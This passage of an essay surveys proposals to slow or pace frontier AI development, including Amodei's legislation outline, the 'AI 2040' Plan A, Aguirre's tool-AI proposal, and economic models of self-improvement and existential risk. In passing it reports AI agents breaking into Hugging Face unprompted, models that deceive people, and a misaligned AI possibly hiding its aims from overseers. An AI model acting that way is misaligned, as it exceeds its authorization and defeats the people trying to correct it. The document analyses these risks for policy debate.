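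Buterin, the critic most sympathetic to acceleration, made some allowance for this in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He would first make AI's developers, deployers and users legally liable for the harm it does. If that wasn't enough, he would want a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need new permission every week from several international bodies, which could authorise all the chips or none.

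### Slowing the most advanced AI

In July 2026 about 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They fear that once AI does most AI research, it could improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. They also say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

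The signatories want the option of buying time for security measures and better oversight, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They also didn't say how long a delay should last or how to check compliance, which are among the questions they want worked out. This made it easy for people to sign for different reasons. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis.

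*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) asks for a slowdown, partly because of an incident that July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Models can now deceive people and break into computers, so researchers have dangerous behavior to study.

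Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used it well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on alignment, testing, better-run laboratories and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. To check that companies keep their promises, outside evaluators would work inside each one with roughly an employee's access, as supervisors do in some banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Amodei also wants democratic countries to agree on limits and then seek an agreement with China.

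Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* goes through his proposals. Under them, regulators could block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies could not pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements. Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds, so it is hard to tell how much they would slow anyone down.

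His waiting period is more definite. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, although it could use it for safety research immediately. This would limit positive feedback. If each AI could build its successor in three weeks, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations in a year from about 17 to three. If each generation took four months, the wait would cut the number only from three to slightly under two, so the rule slows the process most when the process is fastest. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because the company could keep working with its older models while it waited.

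Accelerationists reply that rivals won't stop. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Andreessen's view that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins. Amodei's answer is to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so that America can slow down without losing its lead. But he also wants China to cooperate, and China has little reason to join an arrangement designed to keep it behind. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the September essay an attempt to preserve American hegemony. Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

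Rivalry between domestic companies is also a problem. While Anthropic was delaying training its next model, Google released four new ones between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Companies that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law. By November the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, were advising laboratories on how to limit that risk.

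Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to the plan, also reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He adds that the largest companies would write the rules and use them to keep others out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but that helps only until one of them catches up. Amodei's proposal probably needs outsiders to scrutinize the regulator as much as the laboratories.

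People who want more caution doubt that the checks on AI companies will work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator thezvi says evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also expects that a company determined to game its risk reports could do so. If he is right, a law would have to specify what evaluators can see.

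### A ten-year delay

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is far more ambitious. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and five co-authors describe Plan A, which is what they think governments should do. In their scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it until 2040.

AI research would continue during those years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that both countries would raise a shared limit on AI's abilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AIs about as good as the best human experts. Enormous numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, and governments would give AIs more authority only once they were very certain that the AIs shared human aims. In an interview with Rodriguez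 and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says a few months would not be enough for this work, because a misaligned AI might hide its aims until it was too late to correct them, and researchers might have to stop and start again several times.

Plan A would check compliance by tracking chips. Only a few companies design or manufacture the chips that advanced AI needs, and most of those chips sit in data centres that are too large to hide. Inspectors would trace them through sales records and move them to sites that both countries could audit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who count chips and install cameras. It also describes chips that can prove their location remotely, for example through the time they take to reply to a coded signal. A chip that replies within five milliseconds can't be more than 750 kilometres away, because nothing travels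 faster than light. Plan A would also require companies to publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that this means "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

Plan A estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. That is one reason its supporters don't want to wait much longer. Astral Codex Ten gives several others, including that arms treaties tend to collapse and that the chance grows of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that better AI might have prevented. Plan A's supporters therefore accept the part of the case for speed that says some dangers add up while people wait, but they think AI is a much greater danger for the next decade.

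More people could also die because of the delay. At the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, about 620 million people would die in ten years. The delay would be responsible for all of those deaths only if superintelligence could have ended all death in 2030 and medicine made no progress in the meantime. In Plan A, AI keeps improving during the delay and reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and Astral Codex Ten predicts a cure for cancer by 2035. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. If expert-level AIs are anything like that productive, accelerationists would give up much less than they fear. If the AIs are less productive, a delay would sacrifice more, but a sudden leap to superintelligence also seems less likely.

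Politics is the weakest part of the plan. Its authors put the chance that anything like it will happen at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. They think China would accept because it is behind and would welcome an enforced tie. Kokotajlo adds that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so America could slow both countries by regulating its own companies first. One of the plan's authors concedes, in a reply beneath the LessWrong essay *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, that China would have less reason to want a tie if it caught up.

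The essay, which also appeared as *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the proposal explains in detail how each country would see what the other was doing, but not how they would make decisions together. For example, they might disagree about whether a model was safe enough to justify raising the ceiling. The reply is that governments would have to muddle through case by case, which would still be better than a race. That may be true, but such a dispute could easily end the agreement.

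Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched, so it wouldn't require the world government that bayeslord fears. It wouldn't restrict ordinary computers at first, but its rules would affect more people the longer the delay lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* accepts that if the production of consumer hardware seemed likely to double, governments might have to ration it or redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

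### Keeping AI a tool

Plan A still ends with superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that nobody should build it, at least for the foreseeable future. He distinguishes three properties of an AI: autonomy (how independently it acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle), and intelligence (how well it performs them). A chess program is brilliant but only plays chess. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives, and a chatbot can discuss almost anything but usually leaves a person to act on its answers. Aguirre calls systems like these tools and would allow very powerful ones. He wants to prevent systems that match or exceed the best humans in all three respects at once.

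A hospital could therefore use one AI to read scans and another to suggest treatments, as long as doctors made the decisions, but it could not hand the whole hospital over to a system that did everything better than its staff. Aguirre thinks such a system would be more like a second species than a machine, and that the future would belong to it even if it treated us well. He doesn't think alignment would solve this. Nielsen argues that even an obedient superintelligence would be extremely dangerous in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to acquire weapons to kill nearly everyone. If they are right, a decade of alignment research would leave part of the problem unaddressed.

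Aguirre proposes that governments measure the computing power companies use and cap it for both training and running AI, partly through security features in the chips. Developers who combined all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Makers of tools would have some protection from liability. He sets no date for lifting the restrictions. He writes that humanity might one day choose to build something more powerful, but only after it has learned enough to do so safely and has deliberately decided to.

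Aguirre answers the objection about forgone cures by saying that people can get the benefits from tools. He is partly right. AlphaFold, which does little besides predict the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists. But his proposal would probably delay some cures, because an AI that could plan and run a whole research programme would find them sooner. On rivals, Aguirre argues that superintelligence would take power from whoever built it, so a country that got there first would have won nothing. That gives a government a reason not to race only if it believes him, and one that expected to keep control of its AI would carry on.

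The boundary between tools and forbidden systems has also become harder to enforce. A developer can make a chatbot much more autonomous by giving it access to a computer and letting it run unsupervised. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined broad abilities with considerable independence, though they fell short of the best humans in many ways. A ban on the combination would therefore have to cover how people use a model as well as how they train it. Aguirre's caps on computing power would be easier to enforce, but governments would have to keep lowering them as better methods achieved more with fewer chips.

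Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stricter measure. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, and that Casar renewed his call for it after Amodei published his outline. Accelerationists can fairly object that someone would have to enforce such a ban indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about any long delay. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous AI becomes easier to train in secret, and halting that improvement entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of the economy. Aguirre replies that the race also concentrates power, first in the few companies that own the most capable machines and eventually in the machines themselves.

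## Is capital a runaway loop?

Land and the founders of e/acc both assume that capital and technology keep speeding each other up. Left accelerationists reply that capitalism now holds technology back. Their disagreement is partly about facts. Growth feeds on itself to some extent, since better tools help people make better tools. But ideas get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. The loop runs away only if each gain speeds up the next enough to outweigh the rising difficulty.

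### When feedback runs away

Economists often start from a simple equation:

dA/dt = A^φ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and φ (phi) measures how much existing technology helps with the next improvement. If φ is 1, doubling A doubles dA/dt. Suppose A starts at 1 and t counts decades, so technology initially grows at 10% a year whatever φ is. The table shows the level it reaches.

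| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | – |

With φ at 0.5, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls to 5% after 20 years and below 3% after 50. With φ at 1, the rate stays at 10%. With φ at 1.5, the rate keeps rising and A becomes infinite after 20 years, though something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of energy, would stop this growth first.

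All three columns involve positive feedback, because a higher A always makes A rise faster in absolute terms. Land may therefore be right that trade and industry excite each other, but the process could still slow down in percentage terms. Even the workshop of self-reproducing machines has a φ of only 1.

The historical evidence on φ mostly counts against Land. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research that puts φ well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Those industries kept up their growth by putting ever more effort into research. If φ is 0.5 and progress is proportional to the number of researchers, growth of 10% a year requires 5% more researchers every year, which doubles their number about every 14 years. Growth of this kind slows down when firms run out of people to hire, though it may look like a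 runaway process from outside.

Land's case is stronger over thousands of years, because economic growth did speed up over that time. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that larger populations had more ideas, which allowed the world to feed larger populations. That loop weakened when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI might restore it, because a company could spend its profits on chips to get more artificial researchers. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as a contest between diminishing returns and machines that improve themselves.

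### The charge of stagnation

Fisher thought capitalism looks innovative while it stagnates. Williams wrote in e-flux that Land's engine of innovation "has run dry", and that technology increasingly supports the individual consumer whom Land expected it to erase. Williams concluded that capital alone would not produce a radically new society.

Fisher's best-known evidence came from music, but culture can stand still while engineering advances. A slowdown in productivity would be better evidence, since a φ below 1 predicts one whenever research effort stops growing fast enough. That explanation would also trouble the left accelerationists, whose argument requires capitalism itself to be the cause. If progress slows because people have already found the easy ideas, changing who owns the laboratories won't make the remaining ideas easier to find.

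Lê argues that firms protect their profits by holding back investment and research. A company that earns $100 million a year from a drug would gain only $20 million a year by replacing it with a better one that earns $120 million, whereas a newcomer would gain the full $120 million. The company may reasonably leave the better drug undeveloped and use its patents to keep the newcomer out. In his 2018 paper, Lê wanted an anti-capitalist politics to free science from serving capital accumulation.

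Land could reply, as he does about the Italian cities, that nobody can withhold an invention for long if a rival can use it. This is a good answer for AI, where several companies sell similar models, but a weaker one for patented drugs. The large technology companies are not holding back investment at present. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from the year before. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans.

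Such spending counts against Lê's objection in this one industry, but it doesn't show that capital is a runaway loop. Companies would also have to spend more if progress were getting harder. And investors can be wrong, as many were about British railways in the 1840s.

### Measuring the loop in AI research

AI research is the likeliest place to find a φ above 1. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same chips, and a more capable AI can help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and his eight co-authors ask whether this loop is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", by which they mean that progress would speed up even if companies added no people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

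1. how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
2. how much a more capable AI adds to research effort
3. how much better algorithms raise the AI's capabilities

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. They use a value of 1 for the response of algorithms to effort, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. Those 7 points would have to roughly triple research effort to bring about the next tripling unaided, which means about 15% more effort per point.

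Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, seven points would not quite double research effort, and without more people or chips the acceleration would fade.

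The fourfold gain is probably too high, as the economists acknowledge, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% a point. But the average gain per point can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 10%, the last eight must have multiplied it by about 3.6 to reach a fourfold gain. That would be more than 17% a point, and the loop would already be past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is probably increasing.

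The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve. The estimates they collect range from about threefold to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. At tenfold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%, but a gain that large fits badly with the rest of their model. Combined with the four- or fivefold yearly growth in training compute, it should have raised Epoch's index by about 25 points a year, and Epoch finds a trend of about 14. With a threefold gain, the predicted rise is about 17.

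So the evidence leans slightly against a self-sustaining loop in AI research today. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the laboratories have found

Anthropic has published a more direct measure of automation. The company reports that Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people still supervising. These ratings call for some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make them.

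Even if the ratings are right, the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the remaining work, so the true gain may be larger, but Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

Other figures from the company fit this pattern. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, reports that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the overall speed. Anthropic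 could ease the bottleneck by letting Claude make more of the judgements. In April 2026 its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time at choosing what to do in AI research, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

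*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. A company that buys such a robot gets a burst of progress, then returns to roughly its old pace. The loop would continue only if the low apples helped the company build a robot with a longer reach.

Ramez Naam, a writer and technology investor, is sceptical for a related reason. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although its models' general scores have kept rising. If he is right, the models are improving less at the work that would help build better models. But one company's test is weak evidence, and a flat score could mean that the tasks are too hard to show partial progress.

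OpenAI evidently thinks its agents are worth paying for. A company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would be $150,000 a year per researcher. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Both figures measure growth in the company's inputs, and they would count against a runaway loop if progress failed to speed up in return.

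### From AI research to capital as a whole

Land's loop is much wider than this, because it runs through trade, industry and finance. An acceleration in AI research might not spread that far. Cunningham and colleagues think it would probably begin with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Noah Smith says in Noahpinion that superhuman AI has already arrived but that the world "remains much the same", apart from the boom in data centres.

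*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody can become good at solving problems without a supply of them. An AI can test a new algorithm thousands of times in a data centre, but it has to wait for a building to settle or a patient to recover. On this view, the loop must pass through the whole economy, as Land believes, and would therefore be slow.

The wider economy could also strengthen the loop. A better model earns more money, which pays for more chips, which train a better model. Some new algorithms work well only at large scale, so a lab that discovers them may need those chips before it benefits much. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the research and economic loops add together. They estimate that the research loop has roughly three-fifths of the strength it needs, but they haven't yet estimated whether the economic loops supply the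 other two-fifths.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when organisations share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation would be on its own. Measurements inside Anthropic or OpenAI could then miss the effect. The finding fits Land's view, which has never tied the process to any particular firm.

If the loop already sustained itself, progress should eventually accelerate, especially while companies are also adding inputs. The world's stock of AI chips has more than tripled in computing power each year since 2022. Epoch's index started rising faster in 2024, but its pace since then has been fairly steady. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening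 so far. That is reasonable evidence against a stall, but a loop that still needs outside help would also be expected to produce a steady rise while companies rapidly add chips and researchers. *Recursive Criticality* warns that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress speed up.

The clearest test would be to stop adding people and chips and see whether progress still accelerated. No company will choose to do that, but a shortage of money could force them all to. The laboratories get most of the money they spend from investors rather than revenue, so for now the economic loop depends on investors continuing to expect profits. Political opposition could weaken it too. Over three years Americans have cancelled about $85 billion of data centre projects, though that is less than an eighth of what the four largest spenders planned for 2026. Land would count the investors' belief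 as part of the loop, because hyperstition is belief that helps make itself true. But investors can still change their minds, and spending would then fall even if the algorithms were still improving.

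## Does going faster lower the total risk?

Whether or not capital is a runaway loop, governments and companies can speed technology up or slow it down. According to the rocket argument, they should speed it up, because risk accumulates for as long as humanity is in the dangerous transition. Some risks do accumulate this way, but others come from advancing the technology, and going faster may make those worse.

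### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which accumulates with time spent in a vulnerable condition, from step risk, which comes from making a transition, however long one waits first. Two countries with nuclear missiles on alert run a state risk, because every year brings another chance of a false alarm. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 ran a step risk. Some of them had wondered whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and had calculated that it could not. If they had been wrong, a month's delay would have helped only if they had used it to find the mistake.

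*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state risk and step risk to AI. A model already in use poses a state risk because it could act against its developers' intentions on any day. Training a stronger model poses a step risk because nobody yet knows what properties the new model will have. This part of the argument favours the accelerationists, since slowing down by itself spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

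An example with invented numbers shows how the two can pull against each other. Suppose humanity needs 30 years of progress at today's speed to reach safety, and each year on the way carries a hazard of 0.5%. Call the speed v, so that v = 1 today and the crossing takes 30/v years. Suppose also that haste adds some danger of its own, because people have less time to test what they build. The total hazard is then

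H(v) = hD/v + kv

where h is the yearly hazard (0.005), D is the distance (30 years of progress) and k is the danger from haste (0.05). The chance of getting through is e^(−H).

| Speed | Years | Hazard from time | Hazard from haste | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 72% |
| 1 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 82% |
| 1.7 | 17 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 84% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 82% |
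| 5 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 76% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 60% |

The safest speed is √(hD/k), or about 1.7 times today's. Going three times as fast as today is no safer than keeping today's speed, and going five times as fast is more dangerous. Maximum speed is safest only if k is zero, in which case going five times as fast would give a 97% chance of getting through safely. If k were above 0.15, the safest speed would be slower than today's. So someone who accepts every other premise of the rocket argument could still want to slow down, depending on the value of k, which nobody has measured.

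An accelerationist can accept that new technology is dangerous, but she has to deny that the yearly danger from haste rises faster than speed does. In the example, doubling the speed makes that yearly danger four times as great for half as long, so the total danger from haste doubles. If doubling the speed only doubled the yearly danger, the total danger from haste would be the same at any speed, and the fastest transition would again be the safest.

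One reason to think delay lowers the risk is that safety research takes time. In Gan's scenario, a company that develops AI at full speed has a 75% chance of losing control of it. The company could instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow its original development schedule up to a year late. Gan assumes that the company's computing power quadruples each year, so once it was a year behind, it could keep to the old schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety work. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

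We can't conclude much from these figures, because the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it were far less productive than he assumes, the company would be exposed to state risk for a year and barely reduce step risk. But the scenario does show why a delay can lower step risk if people use the time for safety research, even though slowness alone can't.

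The effect of extra speed on risk may also depend on where the speed comes from. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on the size of the market they are racing for.

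### Growth that pays for safety

*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) gave the argument for speed an economic basis. In his model, inventors can work on consumer goods or on safety. As people get richer, another car adds less to their lives, while staying alive becomes worth more to them. A rich enough society therefore moves its inventors towards safety, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains. Risk in the model rises, peaks and then falls, and faster growth increases the danger at first but makes it start falling sooner. Aschenbrenner allowed that catastrophe may be unavoidable at any speed if larger economies are much more dangerous and research runs into diminishing returns quickly.

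Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the argument with Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). The paper begins with a world in which the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels, so passing through every level faster can only reduce it. If progress stopped for good, even a small yearly hazard would eventually kill everyone. The two also imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

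This follows only if every influence on the hazard speeds up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample. Suppose dangerous technology advances roughly with the square root of time, while rules and protective tools improve on a fixed schedule that divides the hazard by the square of time. The total hazard is finite, so humanity has some chance of surviving forever. If the technology instead advances with time to the power of 1.5 and protection stays on its old schedule, as it might if parliaments are slow to act, the total hazard becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero.

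Their main model therefore includes a planner who sets safety policy for the whole world and can give up some consumption to lower the hazard. They write the hazard as

δ = cA^α x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and c, α and β are fixed numbers. More technology raises the hazard and more restraint lowers it. At first the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises. Later the planner gives up more and more, and the hazard falls. It falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting survival if doubling someone's consumption more than halves the value of an extra pound to them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that it does, and cite economic studies in support.

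They also estimate the effect of a sudden technological advance. Assuming a hazard of 0.1% a year today that peaks in about 25 years, they find a 65% chance of lasting survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology overnight would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The jump avoids only about 1.1% of hazard, and nobody could make it without adding some risk. If the hurry added more than 1.1%, humanity would be worse off. A ten-year halt at today's hazard would add about 1% of risk, so in this model it would be worthwhile if people used it to reduce the dangers ahead by slightly more than that. Someone who thinks advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe could easily believe that ten years of work would achieve that reduction.

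Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if the acceleration is itself dangerous. People who want to slow AI worry about both possibilities. The planner in the model has no rivals, but real governments do, and they may put off safety measures they would otherwise adopt.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more cautious about step risk, which they call transition risk. If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, running the experiments sooner changes only when a disaster might happen. They show that good policy widens the range of cases in which speed helps, but the overall effect remains ambiguous. In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

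According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate is finite if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The invented example behaves the same way. 2PM treats this result as an argument against hesitating, but the result only rules out standing still forever. It doesn't show whether the world is now going faster or slower than the safest speed.

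A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that risk from AI may be low now and about to climb very steeply. If the peak is high enough, lowering it may matter more than getting past it sooner, and people could lower it by spending more on safety without changing the growth rate.

### Is there safety on the other side?

Every version of the argument for speed depends on the danger eventually falling almost to zero. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", and many people who worry about human extinction agree with him. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that they have good reason to agree.

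Harris (2023), in *Summary*, sets out the argument of Thorstad's paper "High risk, low reward". In a simple version, every century is equally valuable and carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect four more centuries, or five if people remove this century's risk completely. If the risk is only 1% a century, those figures become 99 and 100. The gain is one century in both cases because the risks in later centuries remain. Surviving this century leads to an enormously long future only if those later risks are tiny.

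This weakens the case for extreme caution as much as the case for speed, because the argument for delaying AI for the sake of the distant future also depends on that future being safe. But without a time of perils, the rocket argument fails completely, since there is no reason to hurry through a dangerous period that never ends.

Thorstad objected that danger comes from consumption in Aschenbrenner's first model, whereas the worst risks, such as engineered diseases, plausibly come from technology itself. In the 2024 model technology does raise the hazard, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. It answers that objection, but they still assume that β is greater than α, which means that a society that spends all the gains from new technology on safety will become safer. They need this assumption because without it catastrophe would be certain unless consumption fell to nothing.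 The assumption might fail if an invention allowed one person to kill everyone cheaply, like Nielsen's recipes for ruin, because there might be no useful safety measure to spend the gains on.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises how people calculate the value of preventing extinction. One mistake is to confuse the risk over all of time with the risk in a given period. If the risk is 10% a century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about 0.0027%. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that to only about 0.0030%. Reducing the risk over the whole period by a percentage point would require making many later centuries safer too. He also thinks people ignore background risks and make unwarranted assumptions about how many people will live in future.

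### Whose lives count

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" depends on a figure of the kind Thorstad criticises. Bostrom supposed that ten billion people could live around an average star, and that our supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars. Each second of delay in settling them would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point.

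Bostrom noted in 2003 that the case for putting safety ahead of speed changes if only existing people matter. They would die during a long delay, so they have a reason to want speed, and a utilitarian who counted only them would have to weigh speed against safety. His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence analyzes this case.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he thinks medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

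(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and this is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The figure of 97% also depends on having no third option. When Bostrom allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk if they launched today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, they should launch at once. The table shows some results.

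| Yearly fall in the risk | Highest risk at which to launch at once | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none |
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

People should accept a 97% risk only if waiting would never make AI safer. If safety work cut the risk by a tenth each year, they should wait until it was below 19%. People should wait longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because fast progress soon lowers the risk enough and very slow progress isn't worth waiting for.

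The acceptable risk also varies a good deal between people. At the same rate of progress, someone with ten years left to live should launch at a risk of up to 48%, but someone with sixty years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable. He adds that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off has another reason for haste.

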